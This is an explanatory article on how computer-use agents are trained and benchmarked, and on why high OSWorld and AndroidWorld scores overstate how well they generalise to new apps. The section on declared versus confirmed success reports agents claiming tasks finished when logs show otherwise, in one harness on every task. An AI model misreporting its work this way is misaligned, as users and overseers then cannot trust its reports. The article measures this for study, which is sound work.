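# Why computer-use agents with high benchmark scores can fail simple new tasks

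## How computer-use agents are trained and tested

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. It operates websites, desktop programs and phone apps through the same buttons and menus that a person uses, which makes it attractive for the many programs that other software has no way to control. In 2024 the best agent completed about one task in eight on OSWorld, a leading desktop benchmark. In 2026 the best agents score higher on it than the people whose results serve as its human reference. Yet when the application, the operating system or the state of the screen differs from those in its training, an agent with a high score can still fail a task that an untrained person finds easy. This is partly because of how agents are trained and partly because of what the benchmarks measure.

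### The agent loop

An agent carries out a request one action at a time. One example is "set an alarm for 6:00 PM", an everyday request that *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used to test Android phone agents.

The phone shows its home screen. The agent receives the instruction, a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the on-screen buttons, fields and labels that the operating system maintains for screen readers. The model typically writes a few lines of reasoning, for instance that alarms are in the clock app and the clock icon is in the bottom row, and then names one action. Tran and colleagues allow six actions: tapping a point, long-pressing it, swiping between two points, typing text, pressing a key and waiting. The harness, the software around the model, performs the tap, captures the new screen and sends it back to the model. The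 agent might then tap the alarm tab, the plus sign, the 6, PM and the save button, receiving a new screenshot after each tap.

For each of these taps, the agent has to decide what to do next and then find the right place on the screen to tap. Researchers call the second step grounding. An agent can plan correctly ("choose PM") and still tap the wrong part of an unfamiliar time picker.

When the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps, a program called a verifier checks the final state of the software. For the alarm task, it checks for an enabled alarm at 6:00 PM, regardless of the steps the agent took. The agent fails if it sets the alarm for 6:00 AM or leaves it switched off. Clock apps store alarms differently, so Tran and colleagues wrote a separate verifier for each app to check the same condition.

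Screenshots don't show everything that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, lists application memory, files and network state among the things they miss. In an example from *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026), a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Agents therefore keep a record of what has happened so far. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at step t as sₜ = (oₜ, hₜ), where oₜ is the current screenshot and hₜ holds all the earlier screenshots and actions. The agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing the next action, is a probability distribution π(aₜ | sₜ, q) over possible actions aₜ, given that state and the instruction q. A trajectory is the full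 sequence of screens and actions in one attempt. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's internal weights.

### Three stages of training

Training usually starts with general pretraining, in which a model learns from very large collections of text and images. Most of this material has nothing to do with operating software, but it teaches the model language, how to read text in images, and general knowledge, such as that a plus sign usually means "add". A help page in the collection may even explain how to set an alarm. The model cannot learn the effects of its own actions from this material, because it has not yet acted on a screen.

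In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people or other models carry out tasks while a recorder saves each screen and action. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the recorded action when it receives the same screen and history. Gu and colleagues, who fully document a case on phones, start from the weights of UI-TARS, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model of the Qwen2-VL design that its developers had already fine-tuned on a large set of annotated trajectories. A model learns the format of actions from recordings, along with habits of software use such as scrolling to see more and closing a dialog before going on.

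Recordings cover only the screens that the demonstrators visited. Someone who knows the clock app seldom opens the bedtime settings by mistake, so the recordings show little about how to get back out. Hu and colleagues add that a fixed set of demonstrations captures particular versions of an interface, while updates and redesigns keep changing it.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks in live software. The reward is 0 at every step until the last, where it is 1 if the verifier passes the attempt and 0 if it fails it. Gu and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the rewards of the group. In its standard form, the algorithm gives every attempt a value A = (r − m) / d, where r is that attempt's reward, m is the group's mean reward and d is the standard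 deviation of the group's rewards. If the agent tries the alarm task eight times and succeeds twice, m is 0.25 and d is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Unlike training on recordings, this stage shows the agent the screens that its own mistakes produce, and it sometimes recovers from them. But each attempt gets a single score at the end, which applies to every action in it, and Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps. When an attempt succeeds, a pointless detour therefore becomes more probable along with the taps that mattered. If all eight attempts fail, every r equals m, every value is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task.

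Reinforcement learning is also limited to software that somebody has installed, equipped with a verifier and made easy to reset thousands of times. Programs that hold real money or need a personal login rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a maker of contracting software to turn the kind of work its customers do into training and evaluation tasks. The software maker is the first of a small number of such partners, which suggests that at least some specialised training environments are still built one product at a time.

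### The main benchmarks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on a real desktop operating system inside a virtual machine. The tasks involve web and desktop applications, files, and work that moves between several programs, and some begin from an intermediate state instead of a clean desktop. Each task has a configuration that sets up the machine and a script that checks the result. In July 2025 the maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty. The release included results from the maintainers' own runs under uniform settings.

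WebArena tests agents on simulated websites, which, unlike real ones, do not change between runs. Its 812 tasks are built from 241 templates. A template is a task with blanks, such as "set an alarm for [time]", and an instance is a template with the blanks filled in. WebArena checks results by comparing web addresses and text.

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Its predecessor, Mind2Web, has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites but no live environment, so researchers could only compare an agent's steps with a recorded human demonstration. Researchers do not control a live site's pages or database, so a person or a language model has to judge success from the agent's trajectory.

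*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates across 20 phone apps and fills them with new values for each run, so the number of possible instances is practically unlimited. Everything else stays fixed: the emulated phone model, the Android version, the version of each app, and the device clock, which returns to 15:34 on 15 October 2023 before every task. At launch, the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks and people completed 80.0%. Tran and colleagues report that recent systems exceed 90% on live Android benchmarks.

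Flaws in tasks and graders make scores on all of these benchmarks less accurate. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 verdicts of failure from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong.

### OSWorld's scores since 2024

When Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks and people completed 72.36%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces later results for the Verified version from the maintainers' workbook (Yutori sells an agent itself). The highest result dated 28 July 2025 was 53.1%, from a system that paired OpenAI's o3 with a separate grounding model; the best single model scored 43.9%. In December 2025, a framework that made ten attempts at each task and selected one scored 72.6%, the first result above the human figure. Single models working from the screen alone passed the human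 figure in April 2026.

Pillai and colleagues report that frontier agents had exceeded 85% by July 2026. On 7 August, the highest score on the leaderboard was 90.2%, from an agent framework by the company Intelligence Indeed that can run code as well as click. Among models that worked only through the screen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 86.0%.

The human score of 72.36% was measured on the original tasks, before the repairs, so the comparison with people is only approximate. Scores also depend on the harness settings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Adjusting for such differences would not eliminate the rise in agents' scores from 12% to about 90% in little more than two years.

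Because top scores leave little room for improvement on OSWorld-Verified, developers have begun to report results on a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and at its release in June 2026 the best configuration completed 20.6% of them. Most figures published since then give partial credit. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed 72.6% on an offline subset and no OSWorld-Verified figure, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first at 77.9%. Steel's separate leaderboard lists the same Claude result as 41.7% under strict scoring and notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

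### The generalisation gap

A benchmark score is an average over one collection of tasks. To measure how well an agent's skill transfers, researchers need two collections and a rule about what they may share. Gu and colleagues define this rule using a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition function that determines how each action changes the state, and a reward. The contextual version adds a context c, which is drawn at the start of each attempt and stays fixed until the end. The context determines which screens the agent can encounter and what its actions do there. It might be one instance of a task, a task template or an application, and the definition can also be extended to a platform such as Android or Windows.

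Let C₁ be the set of contexts in training and C₂ the set of contexts at test, with no member in common, and let p(c) be the agent's success rate in context c. The generalisation gap is

G = (mean of p(c) over C₁) − (mean of p(c) over C₂).

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts in its training contexts and 50% in comparable new ones has a gap, G, of 30 percentage points. G is informative only alongside the success rates, because an agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts in both settings has no gap but is of little use.

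The alarm task can be "new" to an agent in different ways. In the table below, the test request is always the same, and only the agent's earlier practice differs.

| Level of novelty | Practice in training | At test: "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Alarms for other times, in the same clock app | A new time |
| Template | Timers and world clocks in the same app, never an alarm | A new kind of task |
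| Application | Alarms in one clock app | A clock app that is new to the agent |
| Platform | Alarms on an Android phone | A desktop computer |

Gu and colleagues built training and test sets for the first three levels from AndroidWorld and found that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink as more of the context becomes new. Their application level is harder than the one in the table because the held-out apps have their own tasks, so an agent may train on a calendar app and be tested on a camera app. Tran and colleagues keep the goal and change only the app, which better isolates the effect of the interface. Gu and colleagues' held-out set is also small, with 48 instances from 16 templates in five apps, so one unusual app could noticeably change the average.

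Neither study tests a change of platform. The formalism also fits a new platform poorly, because it assumes that all contexts share one set of actions, while a desktop has a right mouse button and a phone has swipes. Rawles and colleagues adapted a web agent to Android and found it weaker than the agent they had built for the phone. But those were two different agents, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much of the difference came from the platform.

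A more basic difficulty with commercial models is that outsiders do not know C₁. Even in published research, Gu and colleagues complain, earlier studies either trained and tested on the same tasks or made up training tasks without checking for overlap with the test. Outsiders can, however, compare an agent's results on software that is probably familiar to it with its results on software that probably is not. Tran and colleagues take the mean success rate on apps from outside AndroidWorld and subtract the mean on AndroidWorld's own apps, weighting every app equally. Their figure has the opposite sign to G, so a negative number means that the agent did worse on the new apps. It estimates the gap only to the extent that the guess about familiarity is right.

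### Simple tasks and new tasks

A simple task here is one that takes few steps and that an untrained person finds easy. Researchers can check both conditions. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues had annotators perform the tasks, rate their difficulty and estimate how many steps each would take with the actions available to an agent. Tran and colleagues paired tasks with apps and kept a pair only if a person could complete the task using the same six actions as the agent. Setting an alarm is simple by this standard, unlike an OSWorld 2.0 task that takes a person an hour and a half.

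A task's novelty, by contrast, depends on the agent's training. The alarm task is no harder for a person just because a particular model has never practised it, and a model may have practised some very long tasks many times.

When test tasks are both less familiar and harder than the training tasks, either difference could explain a lower score. In mid-2026 the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, while the best configuration completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0. That gap may not reflect a failure to generalise, because an OSWorld 2.0 task takes an agent some 318 tool calls, and an agent could well go wrong over that many steps even in software it had practised on extensively. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by balancing difficulty across their splits. On AndroidWorld's three-level difficulty scale, the training and test averages are both 1.68 for new instances, 1.70 and 1.72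 for new templates, and 1.68 and 1.69 for new apps. Difficulty on that scale therefore cannot account for much of any drop they observe. Difficulty for a model may still differ, since a small unlabelled icon barely slows a person but can stop an agent altogether.

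## What a benchmark score and a single failure can show

An agent that scores 90% on OSWorld-Verified has left the software in a state that the verifier accepts on nine tasks in ten. How much skill this takes depends on the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 361 of them when the best score was just under 70%. It left out eight that need a Google account, as most evaluations do. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. Most of the published percentages count only the classifications on which both agreed.

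### What the OSWorld tasks require

Most of the tasks are short. The median task needs six steps, counting clicks, text entries and keyboard commands. In a typical task, the agent has to fill the background layer with green in an image that is already open in the editor GIMP. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. All the tasks run on Ubuntu Linux, mostly in open-source programs such as the LibreOffice office suite. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can do short, everyday jobs in a fairly small set of well-known programs.

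Many of these jobs also need less clicking than one might expect. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In a further 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended work in the graphical interface. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would use the menus, but a short script can edit the cells directly, and the verifier accepts either. Some agents use scripts even when their harness has no tool for running code. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to build a table of contacts. An agent can open a terminal window and type into it, so the 86.0% that Yutori lists for the best model without a separate coding channel may include some scripting.

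Skill at scripting transfers differently from skill at clicking. A redesign of a spreadsheet program's menus would hardly affect an agent that edits the files by script. The same agent would be stuck in a phone app or a company's web portal that gives no access to the underlying files. Passing the blank-cells task by script doesn't show whether the agent could find the right command in an unfamiliar menu.

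Another part of the score depends on guessing what an instruction means. One task reads, in part, "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right". This could mean the text inside the box or the box itself. On two of the slides the boxes also form a group, so "the first textbox" might be the group or only its top member. One reviewer thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other thought one reading was the best guess, and it turned out to be the intended one. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the people tested for *OSWorld* failed about that many. This limit is rough, since people may also have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks. An agent can get better at such guesses, perhaps by practising on similar tasks, without getting better at operating software.

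About 10% of the tasks contain serious errors, which the reviewers consider ordinary for AI benchmarks. Some errors cause the verifier to reject correct work. In one task the stored answer is 24.93, while the reviewers calculated 25.27. In another, the agent has to find a hire car for certain dates, and the verifier requires a noon pick-up that the instruction doesn't mention. Other errors let bad work pass. One spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants it "a little bit" smaller, but the verifier checks only that the zoom went down, so a useless 10% would pass. Qian's audit covered only verdicts of failure, so it doesn't estimate how often graders accept bad work.

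The tasks have also changed. The July 2025 release altered most instructions and verifiers, and the maintainers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores go up even though no agent has improved. Roughly 10% of tasks also depend on live websites. The verifier for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable. From the score alone, the agent would seem unable to cope with the changed website, even if it had found the right hotel.

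These flaws make it hard to interpret a difference of a few points between two agents, but they are much too small to explain the rise from 12% to about 90%. Epoch AI accepts that much of the earlier progress reflects real improvement in computer use.

### WebVoyager and the search engine

The overstatement was much larger for web agents. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every attempt by six agents. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks. Only two of the five newer agents, Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

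The six agents are now outdated, and their scores don't show what current models can do. In September 2026, OpenAI used Mind2Web to test speed. It reported that GPT-6 Astra in an updated harness completed tasks 1.9 times faster than its predecessor, but gave no success rate. The 2025 study is still useful because it explains how a score of 90% came about.

Xue and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It does nothing else on the website. It completed 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. A language model had generated many of those tasks from a smaller set of examples, and a large share of them were simple look-ups. The same agent completed 22 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. It succeeded on nearly half of the easy tasks (five steps or fewer for a person), 18% of the medium ones and 3% of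 the hard ones (at least eleven steps).

The grading of WebVoyager contributed too. A language model judged the attempts, and its judgments often differed from people's. Xue and colleagues developed a replacement that lists the task's requirements, picks out the screenshots relevant to them, and then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It still disagrees with people about 15% of the time.

The tasks, websites and graders all changed between the two benchmarks, and Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google, so nobody can say how much of the fall from about 90% to 61% was due to a failure to generalise to unfamiliar websites. The comparison with SeeAct may also be biased, because SeeAct's developers had already tested it on live Mind2Web tasks, and 167 of the 300 new tasks come directly from Mind2Web. The naive agent gives firmer evidence, since it could not operate a website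 at all and still passed half of the sampled tasks.

Websites also change quickly enough to make much of a benchmark outdated within a few years. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution.

### Averages over familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and perfect graders can hide a weakness, because its score is an average. Suppose that 80% of the tasks use software that an agent has practised on and that it succeeds on 95% of those. On the remaining 20%, in unfamiliar software, it succeeds on 40%. Its score is

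0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84.

An agent that succeeds on 84% of tasks in both familiar and unfamiliar software gets the same score as the first agent. It has no generalisation gap, while the first agent has a gap of 55 percentage points (95% in familiar software and 40% in unfamiliar software). If further training raises the first agent's success in familiar software to 99% and leaves the other rate unchanged, its score rises to 87.2% and its gap widens to 59 points. A developer who tracked only the score would see the improvement but miss the wider gap.

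A very high score limits how badly an agent can do on the benchmark's tasks in unfamiliar software. Let S be the score and u the share of tasks in such software. In the worst case, the agent passes every familiar task, so its success rate on the unfamiliar ones is (S − (1 − u)) / u. For the leading score of 90.2%, this minimum is 51% if 20% of the tasks are unfamiliar, but only 2% if 10% are. OSWorld's programs and tasks have been public since 2024, so the unfamiliar share may well be small for a model trained in 2026.

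### Repeated runs of the same task

People can also read too much into a failure. Suppose an agent sets an alarm in a familiar clock app and then fails to set one in a new app. It will fail one time in ten if its true success rate in the new app is 90%, and one time in two if the rate is 50%. The failure is five times as likely under the lower rate, so it is some evidence of a problem but far from conclusive. Three failures in three independent attempts would be 125 times as likely under the lower rate.

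Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much agents' results vary when the task stays the same. They ran Agent S3, using GPT-5, ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on about 42% it passed some runs and failed others.

Pass^k measures reliability as the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If an agent passes a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, seven successes in ten runs give an estimated Pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%. The benchmark figure is the average over tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. The more familiar Pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so it rises with k.

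The study then tried to remove possible sources of variation one at a time. Each cell of the table below gives two percentages, first the success rate in a single run and then the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed.

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 56.1 / 41.6 | 67.5 / 55.7 | 51.6 / 35.5 |
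| Clarified instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, no explanation | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, with targeted feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 71.0 / 61.8 | 71.3 / 63.2 | 56.7 / 43.5 |
| The same, after a second round of planning | 72.5 / 65.1 | 73.0 / 66.2 | 56.3 / 42.4 |

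The first row shows that the variation is uneven across tasks. If GPT-5 had a 57.6% chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only 19% of them. The actual figure is 45.4%, so it must nearly always pass many tasks and nearly always fail many others, with a smaller group that it passes about half the time.

Some of the variation comes from chance during execution. A language model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely candidates, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness in three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still completed fewer tasks in all three runs than in a single run. A model without randomness gives the same output for the same input, so the remaining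 variation presumably came from small differences in the environment, such as how quickly a window opened. Purely cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude's rate over three runs by 5.5 points, a statistically significant drop, but barely changed Kimi's.

Ambiguous instructions matter more, at least for GPT-5. When the researchers rewrote each instruction to state what the verifier checks, GPT-5's success rate over three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Many of its failures evidently came from wrong guesses about what the task's author wanted. Retries with targeted feedback helped all three models further. An ordinary user cannot read the verifier's code, so these gains are best taken as a measure of how much the original instructions differ from what the verifier checks. They don't predict how well an agent would do with a user who merely writes more carefully.

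The evidence on plans is more mixed. An agent may export a table through a menu in one run and write a script in the next, and one method may be less dependable than the other. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a plan based on its own earlier successes and failures, its success rate over three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% in two rounds. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% and then partly recovered. The researchers suspect that their feedback model cannot easily detect the changes Claude makes with code, which it uses often. A plan drawn from earlier runs makes an agent more consistent, but it also contains knowledge about that task, so GPT-5's gain may be due partly to practice.

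### Long tasks and unfamiliar tasks

Mistakes can compound over a long task, so length alone can lower an agent's score even in familiar software. The clearest evidence is *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators. Its median task takes a person about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld's. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, had the best result at launch. It fully completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

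The two numbers differ so much because tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and full completion requires passing every one. If the checkpoints carry equal weight, an agent that passes 26 of 27 earns 96% partial credit but doesn't complete the task. Partial credit therefore gives a better idea of how much of the work an agent can do, while full completion is more useful for judging whether someone can hand it the whole job.

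Completion rates on the benchmark fall steeply as tasks get longer. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%, and none completed any longer task. Longer tasks may be harder in other ways too. The paper also reports that agents often fail tasks that people find easy, so a task's difficulty for people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for agents.

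Unfamiliar software is another possible cause of the low scores. OSWorld 2.0 adds specialist programs, such as the audio editor REAPER and the music notation program MuseScore, and 31 websites built for the benchmark. Agents may have had little practice with any of these. But the paper attributes most of the trouble to agents forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived while they were working, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their results. In the analysed attempts, agents mostly handled basic clicking and coding well, but they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

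If this account is right, agents that knew every program thoroughly would still show a good part of the shortfall. Unfamiliar software could still contribute to it. Agents spent 13.8% of their activity working out what the available tools do and 10.1% carrying out actions, and some of that 13.8% may reflect lack of practice. The analysis of behaviour also draws on only one run per model. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test agents on long tasks in software they have practised on and short tasks in software they have not.

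Scores have risen quickly since June. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, lists Claude Opus 5 on its leaderboard for the benchmark at 44.33% full completion and 77.67% partial credit. A second entry for the same model, also at maximum effort, shows 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation for the difference. The scores may differ because, as Steel notes, the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading.

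Steel also records that developers report their partial-credit results in different ways. Anthropic's 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 is an average over five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs on the subset of tasks that work offline. The best of several runs is never lower than their average. Partial credit and full completion can also rank two agents in opposite orders. An agent from the company Simular has 73.0% partial credit and completes 28.25% of tasks, which puts it ahead of the lower of the two Opus 5 entries on partial credit but behind it on full completion.

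We also cannot tell how much of the rise in scores since June comes from agents getting better at long tasks. The XLANG Lab has published the tasks, the websites and recordings of agents at work, and later models may have trained on these or on close imitations. If so, part of the benchmark is no longer new to them.

### Declared success and confirmed success

In everyday use there is usually no verifier, so a person relies on the agent's own report that it has finished. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with a record of what the agents had done. It used six mock websites, in Russian, for activities such as buying train tickets and searching for hotels. Whenever an agent chooses a date or puts an item in the basket, the website logs the action. A task counts as done if the log contains all the required entries with the right details, so a rail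 booking that has to meet seven conditions fails if only the fare is wrong.

In most of the 24 pairings of a model with a harness, agents declared success more often than could be confirmed from the log. The difference was largest, at 41 percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Luna in the OpenManus harness, where it declared all 152 tasks finished but only 59% were confirmed. In the OpenHands harness, the same model declared 63.8% finished, and 62.5% were confirmed.

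That contrast makes it doubtful that the 41 points measure overconfidence in the model. OpenManus also declared success on every task with two other models, so its declarations in those runs can't be used to tell which tasks were done. Agents can instead declare success less often than they achieve it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands, 46.1% of tasks ended in a declaration of success, but according to the log, 57.2% were completed. Several agents that work only from screenshots also solved tasks without reporting that they had finished.

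The harness also affects whether the agent succeeds. GPT-5.6 Luna's confirmed success ranged from 59.2% to 79.6% across five harnesses, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 57.2% to 82.2% across three. Emelyanov and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a range of 20 points or more over 152 tasks. A user who moves an agent to a new website and a new harness at the same time could see a large drop in success that the website didn't cause.

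### A comparison that would isolate the gap

WebPageBench also allows a much cleaner test. Of its 152 tasks, 87 are variants of the others, and 82 of these change exactly one control. For example, the variant of one rail-booking task replaces a pop-up calendar with the browser's own date field but keeps the same instruction and condition for success. Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. They haven't yet reported this gap, because the published scores combine the two groups.

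Even this small change affects what the agent has to do, as well as how the page looks. The calendar takes one click if the right month is already showing, while the date field requires the agent to write "4 October 2026" as numbers in the correct order. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, a researcher would have to check that the two versions are about equally difficult.

The goal should also stay the same, as when Tran and colleagues have an agent set the same alarm in different clock apps. The instruction should state everything the verifier checks, so that a lucky guess in one app and an unlucky one in the other are not mistaken for a difference in skill. The model, harness and step limit should not change. The app is then the only planned difference, and the researcher can run each version many times.

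The number of runs matters a good deal. Suppose that an agent's true success rate is 80% in the familiar app and 50% in the new one. With ten independent attempts in each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points, so even a true gap of 30 points could easily disappear in the noise. With a hundred attempts in each, the standard error is about 6 points. Those extra attempts make the estimate for this one new app more precise, but they say nothing about the next app, which may have a clearer layout or a more confusing one. A claim about new apps in general needs a sample of them.

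The repeated attempts in the familiar app are as important as those in the new one. If an agent sets the alarm in 70 of 100 attempts in the familiar app and in 68 of 100 in a new app of similar difficulty, it is unreliable in both, and its 32 failures in the new app are little evidence of a generalisation gap.

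## The same task in different software

### Changing only the app

Tran and colleagues ran a comparison much like this one on Android phones. Their benchmark, AnyAppBench (September 2026), covers ten kinds of app, including clocks, calendars, contacts and maps, with ten task templates for each kind. An agent attempts each template in the app that AndroidWorld uses for that purpose and in several apps that AndroidWorld does not use. This gives 11 original apps, 41 new ones and 520 template-app pairs. Each template has the same goal, starting state and step limit in every app.

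Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents, three times on each pairing. Two are hybrids, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1 plans and a separate model finds the place to tap. The other 11 succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 percentage points (confidence interval 9.1 to 14.1). The researchers calculated the interval by resampling individual combinations of agent, app and task, so it probably understates how much the result depends on which apps they chose.

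Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new. Every agent did worse on average in the new apps, on both groups of templates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 11 agents, fell from 81.1% to 52.1% on the 48 templates based on AndroidWorld tasks.

Agents struggle far more in some apps than in others. On the seven new clock templates, four of which involve alarms, the 13 agents succeeded 86.8% of the time in Google Clock and 17.6% of the time in an app named Clock You. Gemini passed every attempt in Google Clock but only 23.8% in Clock You. Across all ten contacts templates, the agents' success rate was about 39 percentage points lower outside Google Contacts. It was only about 3 points lower outside the original file manager, and slightly higher in the two new map apps than in the original one.

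In one recorded case, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact for Jack White and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it typed the name and number and did not finish saving and starring the contact.

Tran and colleagues picked the new apps for variety. They compared candidates on properties such as menu depth and the number of main screens, removed near-duplicates, and fixed the list before testing any agent. Performance might therefore drop less when the new app closely imitates a familiar one.

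### Whether a general plan helps

An agent might fail in a new app because it has lost track of what the task involves. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone, without seeing the app. For setting an alarm, the sub-goals might be to open the alarm section, add an alarm, set the time and save. Five of the smaller agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list.

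In five categories (SMS, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks), the list raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%. It helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), so the gap between them grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points. The confidence interval for that change runs from −4.4 to +13.1 points, which is too uncertain to count as a real widening. In the other five categories, the list lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%. The gap there narrowed a little, but only because success fell more in the original apps than in the new ones.

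Tran and colleagues conclude that agents in an unfamiliar app know roughly what to do but not where to do it. The results fit that conclusion, but a list could also fail to help because it was poor. Some lists may have been misleading, because their author had never seen the app and an app may organise a task in an unexpected way.

Attempts to classify the failures directly have not settled what causes them. Gemini, used as a judge, attributed most failures to planning, while a Qwen model attributed most to grounding and the execution of actions. The two models gave the same label to only about 26% of the failures they both examined. Human annotators labelled 559 failures, attributing 194 to grounding, 151 to planning, and 51 to a mixture of the two. Only one annotator labelled each failure, so the labels don't show how often annotators would agree.

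The two hybrid agents, which used a separate grounding model, still dropped by between 12.8 and 27.3 points. But the grounding model helped greatly in the clock app Chrono. Gemini and GPT-5.1 failed every attempt there when working alone, but with the grounding model they passed about 91% and 86% of attempts on the new clock templates. Both models could evidently plan those tasks but, when working alone, failed to turn the plans into taps, because of either poor grounding or a technical fault in how the harness handled the app.

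### Tuning to a benchmark's tasks

Splitting the templates by origin can also help show whether an agent is tuned to AndroidWorld. UI Voyager-4B, a small agent, was trained on AndroidWorld's own tasks. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes generating over 7,000 training tasks by changing the values in AndroidWorld's templates and the phone's starting state. The table below compares the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original apps only.

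| Agent, in the original apps | AndroidWorld's templates | New templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 23.2% | −30.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 79.0% | −2.1 points |

The apps are the same in both columns. If the new templates were simply harder, Gemini's score should have fallen too. UI Voyager probably learned AndroidWorld's particular tasks and gained much less skill with the apps themselves. The contrast is very clear in some apps, such as the original SMS app. Both agents passed 94.4% of attempts on its inherited templates, but on the new ones Gemini passed 91.7% and UI Voyager 25.0%.

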